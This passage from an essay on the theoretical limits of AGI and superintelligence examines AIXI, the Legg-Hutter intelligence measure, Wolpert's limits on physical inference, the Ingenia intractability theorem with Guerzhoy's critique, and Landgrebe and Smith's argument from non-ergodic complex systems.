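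Acting is riskier than predicting because an agent may have no way to learn from a bad choice, such as going through a door that locks behind it forever. AIXI therefore does not get the highest possible reward in every environment, but it does get the highest average reward when environments are weighted by their simplicity.

Even AIXI falls short of the whole-world definition, because it can learn only what its observations reveal and control only what its actions affect. If its only actions are pressing two buttons, it can control only what those buttons affect. The theory also assumes that a program could generate the physical world. Most scientists accept this, though Genewein and colleagues note Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can reproduce.

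### A score for every agent

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and *E* is the set of all computable environments, with rewards scaled so that the total in any of them is at most 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score. AIXI has the highest possible score, since it maximises this very quantity.

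The score covers every computable environment but gives very little weight to any particular complicated one. Describing an environment that contains a particular city might take a million bits. Such an environment would contribute at most 2^−1,000,000 to the score, so an agent could be helpless there and lose almost none of its score. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that must be useful in ours. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

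The weights also depend on the choice of the universal computer *U*, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter proved that this choice can greatly affect AIXI's behavior. Theorists had long treated it as a detail, because translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. For some choices of *U*, AIXI initially gives a probability near one to worlds where any departure from a set routine brings zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields some reward, AIXI follows it and never gets the evidence that would correct this error. Leike and Hutter concluded that the Legg-Hutter score is subjective. Majumdar's point that an agent can qualify as an AGI under one mix of tasks and fail under another therefore seems to hold even for a measure designed to include every task.

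### Why nobody can run it

AIXI is uncomputable. To weigh the hypotheses, it has to know which programs will print the history it has seen. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may be about to print the right symbol, or it may be stuck in a loop. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no algorithm can determine which in every case.

The limit on mistakes implies that no program can compute the method's predictions exactly. If one could, a second program could run it and always print the opposite of what it predicts. The second program has some finite length ℓ, so the method can make at most ℓ mistakes when predicting its output, but the method would be wrong every time, which is a contradiction. AIXI can't be computed either, because its plans depend on these predictions.

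A computer can still approach AIXI from below by running every program a little longer on each pass and adding each program's weight once it has reproduced the history. The estimates improve with time, but nobody can tell how close they are. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), even a machine able to solve the halting problem may be unable to compute AIXI's actions unless we accept ones that are only nearly the best.

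Hutter's answer was a computable version called AIXI*tl*. It considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps to choose an action. Each program predicts how much reward it will earn, and AIXI*tl* admits it only if a proof shorter than a set length shows that it never overestimates that reward. In every cycle, AIXI*tl* runs the admitted programs and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest prediction. Hutter shows that, by his own ordering of agents, AIXI*tl* is at least as intelligent as any other agent within the same limits on time and length.

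AIXI*tl* takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps to choose each action. Even if *l* is only 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, that is about 10^301 × *t* steps. A computer running since the Big Bang at 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of today's largest supercomputers, would have completed about 4 × 10^35 steps.

People who call general intelligence intractable sometimes have this figure in mind, but it measures the computation that only one method needs. The winning program itself takes at most *t* steps per action. AIXI*tl* needs the extra factor of 2^*l* because it is designed without assumptions about which programs are likely to be good, so it has to try them all. Evolution produced human brains without trying every possible brain. Showing that AGI is intractable would require a proof that *no* search can find a good program with a feasible amount of computation, and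 Hutter's calculation isn't meant to prove this.

### What the approximations have achieved

The best-known practical approximation is a program that Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues published in 2011. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models that predict the next observation from the last few events. Their program sampled possible futures at random instead of examining every one. It learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man without being told the rules, though it was far from perfect at Pac-Man.

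The intelligence measure also had to be approximated. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) noted that the measure is only asymptotically computable and built a prototype test that scores agents on a sample of randomly generated environments.

Fifteen years later, Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, still describe algorithms that approximate AIXI with a guarantee of improvement as "impractical". With the brute-force versions, each equal step in intelligence takes far more computing than the last. They also accept that the theory has not been the main force behind modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which explains engines but not how to build a modern one.

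The DeepMind researchers see a resemblance between AIXI and current systems. Solomonoff's method compresses data, since a short program that reproduces a long history is a compressed copy of it. Training a large language model to predict text also rewards compression, so they treat it as a resource-limited version of Solomonoff's method. Some recent results suggest that an agent with a good enough predictor needs little separate planning. On this view, current methods might reach ASI without meeting a theoretical barrier, but the researchers call the arguments for this "neither complete nor conclusive". I am more doubtful than they are, because the ideal predictor's guarantees come from considering every program, while a trained network covers only the patterns it has learned.

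### An agent outside its own world

In Hutter's set-up, the agent and its environment are two machines that exchange messages. Each has a memory that the other cannot read or alter. A real computer has no such protection. It heats the room it stands in, and an engineer can open it up or switch it off.

AIXI cannot represent a world that it is part of, because all its hypotheses are computable worlds and AIXI is uncomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that the same problem arises when an AIXI's environment contains another AIXI, because its true environment is then not among its hypotheses. The guarantees about learning no longer apply, because they require it to be.

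Several researchers have tried to modify AIXI so that the agent is part of the world it models. The approach that *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* favors most uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Such questions can lead to contradiction, as when a program asks the oracle what it is about to print and then prints the opposite. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, with probability one half for each answer. The program's output is then also random, which is consistent with the oracle's random answer. An AIXI that uses such an oracle can include other agents like itself among its hypotheses.

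Reflective AIXI also has a computational advantage over the original, because a computer can approximate one of these oracles ever more closely. The resulting algorithm can be stopped at any time and gives better answers the longer it runs. A related agent, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own future behaviour as well as its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to groups of agents that model one another. In the most extreme proposal, the agent is just a collection of bits in the environment's memory, which the environment can overwrite.

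These versions fix the theory's account of the agent's place in the world, but they don't make the agent practical to compute. An algorithm that approaches the right answer in the limit may take longer than the age of the universe to give a useful one.

### Asking a predictor about itself

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) shows that some limits apply to anything that makes predictions about a universe it belongs to. The paper describes an "inference device", which has a set-up and a conclusion. The set-up includes everything that people put into the device beforehand, such as its program, its data and the question. The conclusion is a yes or a no. A device *infers* a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some set-up guarantees a correct answer to whether it has that value. For example, to infer whether the sky will be cloudy or clear at noon, the device must have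 a set-up that correctly answers "Will it be cloudy?" and another that correctly answers "Will it be clear?"

No device can infer its own conclusion. However it is set up, it cannot correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer wasn't no. If it answers no, it is wrong because its answer was no.

The question can be about an ordinary physical object. If the device is connected to a lamp that will light at noon if, and only if, the device says no, then any answer it gives about whether the lamp will be lit at noon will be wrong. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a version that needs no special wiring. Before 11 o'clock, the device is asked whether the universe at noon will be outside a particular set of states. The set contains every state that the laws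 of physics produce at noon from a state in which the device is concluding yes at 11. If the device concludes yes, the universe will be inside the set, and if it concludes no, and the laws are deterministic and reversible, the universe will be outside.

More computing power does not help, because the proof does not depend on how the device reaches its answer. It would apply to a device that could solve the halting problem in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, even if the programmers had already stored the correct fact about the future in its memory. In the lamp example, the device could know all the wiring and work out that the lamp will do the opposite of whatever the device says, but it still couldn't report the outcome correctly through the one channel to which the lamp responds.

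Adding more devices doesn't help either. A second device could correctly predict the lamp, and a third could decide which of the first two should answer each question. But the whole collection counts as one device with its own conclusion, so the same argument applies to it.

The second result is that two *distinguishable* devices cannot infer each other. Wolpert calls the devices Bob and Alice, and they are distinguishable if every way of setting up one is compatible with every way of setting up the other. If each could infer the other, we could ask Bob whether Alice's answer will be yes, and at the same time ask Alice whether Bob's answer will be no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them must be wrong.

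In Wolpert's sense, a device *controls* a quantity if it can force the quantity to take any chosen value and also correctly answer questions about it. Control therefore includes inference, so no device can control itself, and no two distinguishable devices can control each other. The ban on self-control applies only to a device's own conclusion, and doesn't stop a computer from regulating its temperature or rewriting its code. The ban on control also doesn't cover what Wolpert calls semi-control, where a device can force something to happen without necessarily being able to answer questions about it.

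These results rule out the exact version of the whole-world definition. Wolpert also considers a "universal" device, which could emulate every other device and infer every other quantity in its universe. At most one such device can exist, and a physical device could be universal only if it were infinite, and then only at a single moment.

The results do much less to undermine weaker claims. They show that every device fails on *some* question, and the questions used in the proofs depend on the device's own answer. Wolpert proves that some device could infer any particular quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall in Paris, though not that anyone could build this device. He writes that the limitations are unavoidable but "often they are not relevant", since people usually want answers to a specified set of questions. A forecaster could be wrong about the lamp and still predict every storm for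 a century, unless chaos or poor data prevented it.

The results still allow a forecast to account for its own effects in some cases. Wolpert says so explicitly, because control engineers handle such effects all the time. For example, a traffic service may know that drivers will avoid a road if it predicts a jam there, and it can look for a forecast that will still be true after they react. The lamp is difficult because it is wired so that no such forecast exists.

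Wolpert's 2007 paper puts a number on partial success only for two devices predicting each other. He measures accuracy on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means always being right. If each device has two equally likely set-ups, chosen independently of the other's, the product of their accuracies is at most 1/4. For example, both can reach 1/2 if each answers one of two questions about the other perfectly and guesses at the second. The bound allows one device to predict much better than its rival, which is all the comparative version of the definition requires. It doesn't restrict how well either device could predict everything else.

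*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) makes the related claim that an agent cannot in general verify how far ahead its own forecasts are reliable, but it only loosely sketches the argument.

### An upper limit for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues use AIXI to mark the upper end of a scale of intelligence. They place AGI, which they set at the level of the median human, partway along the scale, and ASI considerably further up. Increasingly capable ASIs could approach AIXI but never reach it. They say that their use of the Legg-Hutter score is "not literal" and don't calculate it for people or machines. They use it to support the idea that intelligence is a matter of degree and can exceed the human level. The uncomputability of AIXI is therefore no argument against AGI as they define it, because an AGI only has to match the median human, who falls short of AIXI too.

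They also list the limits that would bind any ASI:

| Kind of limit | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, the least energy needed to erase a bit (Landauer's principle), the greatest speed of computation (Bremermann's limit), and the most information that a finite space with finite energy can hold (the Bekenstein bound) |
| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately enough, such as those on organisms or economies, run at the world's pace; large simulations also take time |
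| Physical manipulation | Some logically possible arrangements of matter are physically impossible, and building the others takes time, energy and materials |
| Ignorance, observation and control | Incomplete knowledge and measurements of finite precision |
| Complexity theory | P versus NP and similar questions, though these limits often concern the worst case, and approximate solutions often do well at far lower cost |
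| Logic | The halting problem, and Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable |

Besides "curing" ageing, they name simulating full human brains and restoring the pre-industrial climate as feats that these limits do not easily show to be possible or impossible. Bremermann's limit, for example, allows about 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram of computer. That is more than 30 orders of magnitude beyond today's chips, so the limit rules out almost nothing that anyone plans to build. It does rule out AIXI*tl* with 1,000-bit programs, because all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, computing at that rate since the Big Bang, would have processed only about 10^120 bits.

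For ageing, the theoretical limits on computation probably matter less than the time needed to test treatments. Designing a drug may involve NP-hard problems, but patients don't need the best possible drug. Finding out directly whether a treatment adds ten years to people's lives takes decades, however capable the system that designed it. Researchers could shorten the wait if they found an early measurement that reliably predicted the result, but whether one exists depends on human biology.

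## The Ingenia theorem on learning human-like behaviour from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that training a machine to behave like a person is intractable, even with records of what people do. Such a machine might be expected to need far less computation than AIXI, which needs so much because it has to be ready for any computable world.

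"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" considers a much weaker AGI than one that can model and control the whole world. It defines AGI as a system that can think and act across as many domains as a person can. Its example is someone who plays chess, works out why her opponent has left the room in anger, and later uses the episode in a novel. The paper accepts that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a program that behaves like a person could exist. It denies that anyone could find such a program by machine learning with a realistic amount of time and data.

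### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw examples of human behaviour that contain no errors or irrelevant detail, and can freely use any learning method, present or future. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it. The situation could be a question and the conversation before it. Each situation is written as a string of *n* zeros and ones, and each behaviour as a shorter string. A probability distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, determines how often each pair comes up.

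Her task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A* no longer than *K* bits, where *K* stands for the memory she can afford. With probability at least δ(*n*), her method must deliver a program for which, over situations drawn from $\mathcal{D}$,

$$\Pr_{s}\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]-\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}\ \ge\ \epsilon(n)$$

In this formula, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*, so the fraction is the success rate of picking behaviours at random. If there are 1,024 possible behaviours and four of them are human-like in each situation, random choice succeeds 0.39% of the time, and the program must beat that rate by the margin ε(*n*). Both δ(*n*) and ε(*n*) must be *non-negligible*, which means that as *n* grows they shrink no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. For example, 1/*n*² is non-negligible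 and equals one in 10,000 at *n* = 100, while 1/2^*n* is negligible and equals about one in 10^30 at the same *n*.

Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set this requirement low, since an engineer who cannot meet it cannot meet a stricter one. They also allow the program to run quickly, so the only difficulty is finding it. They assume very little about what kind of program it is, requiring only that the engineer's programming language can express at least simple neural networks or something equivalent. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting a talk by van Rooij, describes the result as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

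### The reduction

The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver gets a number *k* and can draw examples (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. The solver must decide which of two cases holds, and is promised that one of them does. Either some fast program of at most *k* bits predicts *y* from *x* every time, or no program of at most *k* bits, however slow, does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

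"Noticeably" means by more than $1/2^{n^{1-\delta}}$, where δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to Dr. Ingenia's δ(*n*). With δ = 1/2 and *n* = 10,000, the margin is $1/2^{100}$.

The two cases are very different, but the solver has only examples to tell them apart. Even when a perfect program exists, *y* may look random to anyone who hasn't found it, and there are about 2^*k* programs to try. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that learning problems of this kind are NP-hard.

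Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. The solver could treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, set *K* equal to *k*, and run her method on the examples. It could test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat the process many times and keep the best program. The solver would output "perfect" if that program did better than a coin flip by a non-negligible margin, and "chance" otherwise.

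This procedure almost always gives the right answer. If a perfect program exists, each run of her method has a probability of at least δ(*n*) of producing a program that does better than a coin toss. If δ(*n*) is one in 100, the chance that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%. If no perfect program exists, her method cannot produce a program that does better than a coin toss, because the promise covers every program of at most *k* bits. A few hundred thousand fresh examples are enough to distinguish a program that is right 51% of the time from a coin toss. The procedure takes polynomial time, so her method would make an intractable problem tractable. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists, and call this the Ingenia theorem.

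The proof assumes that no fast algorithm, even a randomized one, can solve NP-hard problems. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, but few complexity theorists would dispute it.

Since *K* equals *k*, the learner's program can be no longer than the perfect one it is looking for. This limit matters in practice, as engineers usually train networks much larger than a task strictly needs. The reduction, as stated, doesn't cover learners allowed such large programs, because a longer program might succeed even in the "chance" case. Even so, if secure ciphers exist, there are data that no fast learner can learn, whatever the size of its program.

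The proof also requires her method to work on whatever data the solver feeds it, and this requirement has drawn the most criticism.

### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues draw very strong conclusions from the theorem. They say it is false and misleading to claim that AGI is inevitable in the foreseeable future. They think a system built within the next few decades or so is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind", or even like one coherent part of it. They reason that engineers made every existing system with a procedure that finished in a feasible time, and no such procedure solves AI-by-Learning, so no existing system is a solution.

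The paper calls today's systems "decoys" because they look human in casual use but differ from people when researchers test them rigorously. It predicts that however much these systems improve, they will still be wrong in exponentially many situations. Guest told ScienceBlog that "we'd run out of natural resources long before we'd even get close". In the same article, van Rooij points out that a person in conversation can draw on something relevant she heard a year ago, or half a lifetime ago.

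They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, which they regard as open-ended in the same way as the whole mind. They also don't think engineers could model the mind piece by piece. If it were feasible to model every piece and join the pieces together, it would be feasible to model the whole, which the theorem rules out.

### Human data and arbitrary data

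In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto objects to the proof, arguing that the symbol $\mathcal{D}$ stands for two different things. When the original paper introduces AI-by-Learning, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it is any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the data from Perfect-vs-Chance. The method would then be no use to the solver, and there would be no contradiction.

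The appendix of the original paper does require the method to learn "regardless of the distribution", and Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work on that reading. But the problem is then to learn any efficiently computable rule from examples, which is not specific to human behaviour. Theorists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some such rules are not learnable.

To show that something has gone wrong, he replaces "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs that a neural network learned to classify well in 2012. None of the mathematics changes, so the same argument would show that this task was intractable. It would also show that no machine could learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The formal problem doesn't distinguish a narrow task like recognising photographs from open-ended human thought. Van Rooij and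 colleagues make that distinction only in words, so it doesn't fix the proof.

The low bar causes a similar difficulty. Suppose that behaviours are 12-character (96-bit) replies and that people might give any of a million replies to each remark. A random string would then be acceptable about once in 8 × 10^22 tries. A program that always replies "I'm not sure" would be acceptable far more often, perhaps after one remark in a hundred, and it meets the theorem's standard as long as that share doesn't collapse when conversations become more complicated. So if $\mathcal{D}$ really were human conversation, a single fixed sentence would do what the theorem is supposed to show no feasible method can do. The low bar also makes it hard to accept the paper's statement that existing AI systems fail to meet it, because language models guess the next word of a human text correctly far more often than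 random guessing would.

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular SAT problem intractable because SAT in general is NP-complete. If every condition in that problem contains only two variables, a fast method solves it. In chess and protein structure, too, the worst cases are harder than the cases that occur in practice.

### A rule on 20 bits

Structure makes a large difference to how hard a rule is to learn. For example, a rule that assigns yes or no to every string of 20 bits can be written as a table with 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries. If the rule is arbitrary, the no-free-lunch theorem implies that a learner who has seen a million entries can only guess the other 48,576.

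Now suppose the learner knows that the answer depends on just three of the 20 bits, but not which three. There are 1,140 ways to choose three bits, and 2^8 = 256 possible rules for any three. That leaves at most 291,840 candidates. (The true number is a little lower, because rules such as "always yes" appear many times.)

The learner can discard every candidate that disagrees with an example. A candidate that is wrong more than 10% of the time agrees with one random example with a probability below 0.9, and with all 156 with a probability below 0.9^156, or about 7 in 100 million. Multiplying by the 291,840 candidates gives a chance of at most about 2% that any bad candidate is left. The usual formula is slightly more cautious and requires 156 examples for at most 10% error with 95% confidence. By then the learner has seen no more than 0.015% of the table. This takes at most 46 million comparisons,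 which a computer can do in a moment.

With 1,000 bits instead of 20, the table has about 10^301 entries, but if three bits still decide the answer, 275 examples are enough.

But the learner has to be able to exploit the structure. If ten of the 1,000 bits matter, about 7,700 examples contain enough information to find a good rule. There are 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten bits, though, and testing each choice against all the examples, at 10^18 comparisons a second, would take more than 60 years. Many rules allow shortcuts, because one relevant bit on its own is often slightly correlated with the answer.

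Parity rules are an exception. Under a parity rule, the answer is yes if an odd number of the relevant bits are switched on. If ten random bits are relevant, knowing nine of them doesn't help predict the answer, so a learner that improves its guess gradually gets no sign of progress until it has all ten. *The subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* describes a guessing game in which a learner's chance of exceeding 51% accuracy is exponentially small in the number of bits, for reasons unrelated to P versus NP. However, a learner that expects a parity rule and has error-free examples can find the rule by solving a set of linear equations.

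This is why Guerzhoy thinks a correct proof would have to deal with inductive bias. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet were convolutional, meaning they look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. This suits photographs, because an edge or an eye can appear anywhere. He concedes that we may never discover the right biases for AGI, but points out that nobody has proved it mathematically impossible.

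### Attempts to repair the proof

A repaired proof would need to reduce a hard problem to learning from real human behaviour. This would first require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which Guerzhoy doubts is easy to give. It might be enough to show that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary, but much of it clearly isn't. Chess moves obey the rules of chess, and most sentences obey some kind of grammar.

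Alternatively, one could look for a part of human behaviour that no machine could learn. People can follow instructions, so in principle the data could include people carrying out any algorithm, even one that scrambles its input beyond recovery. Guerzhoy objects that human working memory is small, so people usually do long calculations on paper. Learning may be much easier if the data include the written steps, because each step is simple, and the problem may be unnatural if they are left out.

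His extreme case is the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a secret random key of the same length. Without the key, neither a machine nor the sender's colleagues can predict the coded message. He adds that people may only ever carry out known algorithms or close variants of them, and that the training data may contain code for these.

Another problem for this repair is that AI-by-Learning measures average success. If 1% of what people do is running ciphers by hand, a machine could fail at all of it and still do very well on the other 99%. Proving that learning human-like behaviour as a whole is intractable would require the unlearnable part to make up nearly everything people do.

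People's own limits also restrict how hard the data can be. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (2020) shows that if a polynomial-time program generates correctly answered training examples for an NP-hard yes/no task, the examples really come from an easier task. This assumes that NP ≠ coNP, a standard conjecture that some "no" answers have no short proof. For instance, someone who writes 3-SAT puzzles and supplies the answers has to know them, perhaps by building each puzzle around a solution, and puzzles built that way are a special kind. Since van Rooij and colleagues allow that all human thinking is tractable, records of it needn't contain the hardest problems in full generality. An easier task can still be difficult to learn, as ciphers show.

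### Replies and restatements

Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. The closest thing to one is a post on X by van Rooij, which Guerzhoy cites, about the kind of arbitrariness involved. The data in the theorem are not completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to generate them. The standard theory of learning instead lets examples come from any distribution, and under it some tasks need exponentially many examples. Blanc, Koch and colleagues prove that at least one of these tasks becomes learnable in polynomial time if a fast program must be able to generate the examples.

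But Perfect-vs-Chance remains hard even with this restriction, which is why the theorem can use it. The restriction also does little to make the data human-like, because a fast program can easily generate strings that no person would write.

In a 2026 article in a psychology journal, van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem for psychologists, some of whom hope to use AI systems in place of human participants. They treat its conclusion as established, saying that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI this way, and they don't discuss which distributions it covers. Some of their other arguments don't depend on the theorem. One, as summarised by Radboud University, where van Rooij works, is that a machine might predict human behaviour perfectly without explaining it, just as people had tables that predicted the tides long before they knew what caused them. That is a good reason for psychologists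 to be careful, but not a reason to think that such a machine is impossible.

Their strongest remaining point is about the burden of proof. Some companies do speak as if more data and computing must lead to AGI, and that claim needs an argument that the method will succeed. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it will, and doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. But saying that success isn't guaranteed is a much weaker claim than saying that it's intractable.

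### Which assumptions fit human behaviour

Part of the trouble is that NP-hardness describes infinite families of problems, while human behaviour at a given time is a single distribution. For any single distribution that some program can imitate, a trivial learning method ignores the examples and prints that program. This method is useless to an engineer who doesn't already have the program, but its existence means that no proof could rule out every fast method for human behaviour alone. A hardness proof would have to cover a family of possible human-like distributions and specify which ones belong to it.

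Children are better evidence that at least one useful method exists. If thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues accept, then a child's brain is a computational system that comes to behave like the people around it after a few years of experience. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method without having to develop it, so she could presumably use the child's. Children differ from her in that they can experiment and ask questions as well as receive examples, and they begin with biases that evolution took a very long time to produce. Whether engineers can find equally good biases much faster is a serious practical question, but the theorem does not bear on it, because its set-up supplies the method.

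Some critics would reject the set-up for the opposite reason. *Why machines will still not rule the world* argues that mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that produce human behaviour. If so, there may be no stable distribution to learn.

Even a repaired theorem would apply to AGI only in part, because AI-by-Learning tests whether a machine does what a person might do. A machine as capable as a typical person could do the same work quite differently. For example, a program that translated contracts without making a tired translator's mistakes might fail a strict test of human-likeness but still be useful to a law firm.

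The theorem predicts that machines learning from human examples will need explosively more resources to reach a given accuracy as situations become more complex. Researchers could check this by lengthening the conversations that a model has to follow, or increasing the number of earlier facts that a good reply depends on, and recording how much more training data the model needs each time. If the requirement grew modestly, human behaviour would look more like the three-bit rule than the arbitrary table, at least over the range tested.

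## Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems that cannot be modelled

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a program that behaves like a person could exist, but argue that no feasible method would find it. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that neither people nor learning methods can produce an adequate mathematical model of the human mind. Computers can only run mathematical models, so a computer a billion times faster wouldn't help.

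Landgrebe and Smith first made this case in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026) briefly restates it and answers the two objections they hear most often, that a computer could in principle simulate a brain and that AI systems now score very well on tests.

### The premises

Landgrebe and Smith don't use the whole-world definition. By AGI they mean a system at least as intelligent as a human being, or one that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. The foreword to their book gives a simplified version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

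1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. It is impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

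They then extend the conclusion to the "Singularity", a point after which AI development would become irreversible and uncontrollable. To reach it, an AI would have to design a machine more intelligent than itself and, at least early on, persuade people to help. They argue that only an AGI could do this.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish "complex" from "complicated" and contrast complex systems with logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. In a review of the book, Simon (2023) lists the seven features they ascribe to complex systems. The parts of such a system and its border with its surroundings change over time. Different kinds of parts interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down. It is also chaotic, so small differences at the start can grow into large ones, and non-ergodic, a term on which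 the 2026 restatement relies heavily. Weather, economies and living things are standard examples.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three meanings of "impossible". Something is technically impossible if it is beyond today's technology, physically impossible if it would break the laws of physics, and mathematically impossible if mathematics alone rules it out, as it does a general algorithm for the halting problem. They mean mainly the mathematical kind, and they apply it even to machines with the general cognitive abilities of a crow. They are materialists who hold that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but that nobody can use those laws to work out what it will do.

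### A gamble that ruins most of its players

A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling a fair die is ergodic, because one person who rolls it 6,000 times and 6,000 people who each roll it once will both average about 3.5.

Landgrebe and Smith's example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. *Time, for a change* (Peters, 2012) presents it as a coin tossed once a minute. Heads increases the player's money by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%, so each toss multiplies her wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. The average of these is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a toss. But a single player who keeps going will get about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. She loses 10% every two tosses, or about 5% a toss.

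After 100 rounds, the mean wealth is about 131 times the original stake, while the median is about half a percent of the stake. Only about one player in seven finishes ahead, and about one in 100 does as well as the mean. The few players who get very long runs of luck hold most of the money.

Landgrebe and Smith use non-ergodicity to criticise machine learning. In machine learning, a model's future performance is estimated from its average error on existing examples, which works if future cases come from the same probability distribution. They argue that a non-ergodic process breaks this condition, so even excellent results in training and testing guarantee nothing about future performance. They conclude that nobody can ever collect an adequate sample of human behaviour, because human intelligence and its environment are both non-ergodic.

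The gamble doesn't support this conclusion, because a fair coin and two numbers describe it completely. Anyone who knows the rule can calculate the mean, the median and the chance of finishing ahead, as above. A learner who didn't know the rule could estimate it from a few hundred recorded rounds. Wealth is non-ergodic in this game, but the factor by which it changes each round is ergodic, because its long-run average is the same for one player as for a crowd. Landgrebe and Smith define a process as non-ergodic *with respect to* some measured quantity, so a modeller can often avoid the problem by measuring something else.

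A player can also change her result without predicting a single toss. Suppose she bets only a quarter of her wealth each round. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9. One of each multiplies it by 1.0125, so her wealth typically grows by about 0.6% a round, and after 100 rounds the median player has nearly twice her original stake. The statistician Leo Breiman showed that the strategy that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, which in this game means betting exactly a quarter.

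### What the argument still needs

Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, and that nobody should infer from it that non-ergodic phenomena can be modelled as if they were regular. The warning is reasonable, but it means the example gives their argument very little support. The gamble shows that two kinds of average can differ. Their argument requires a much stronger example, a process whose rules keep changing in ways that cannot be predicted from past data.

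Those are different properties, since the gamble is non-ergodic although its rule never changes. When a rule does change, a learner may be able to catch up. A supermarket computer that forecast demand from 2019 sales would have been badly wrong in March 2020, when customers emptied the shelves of toilet paper. The change would have surprised the managers too, and new sales figures could have corrected both their forecasts and the computer's. Here too, the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that learning will fail.

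To show that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith need to identify a kind of change that people can cope with and no computer program can. They say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is intelligence. But an adult who handles a new situation can draw on decades of experience and an evolved brain, so these may have prepared her even if her response is new.

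Simon doubts that people cope in the required sense. Nobody copes with a hurricane by having an accurate model of it in her head, and our best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If imperfect models are enough for coping, an AI can cope with them too. If they aren't, people don't cope either, and an AGI doesn't need to cope.

### Can a computer copy a brain?

One theoretical reply to Landgrebe and Smith relies on the universal approximation theorem. Under this theorem, a neural network with one large enough hidden layer can match any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like. So if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network can produce it.

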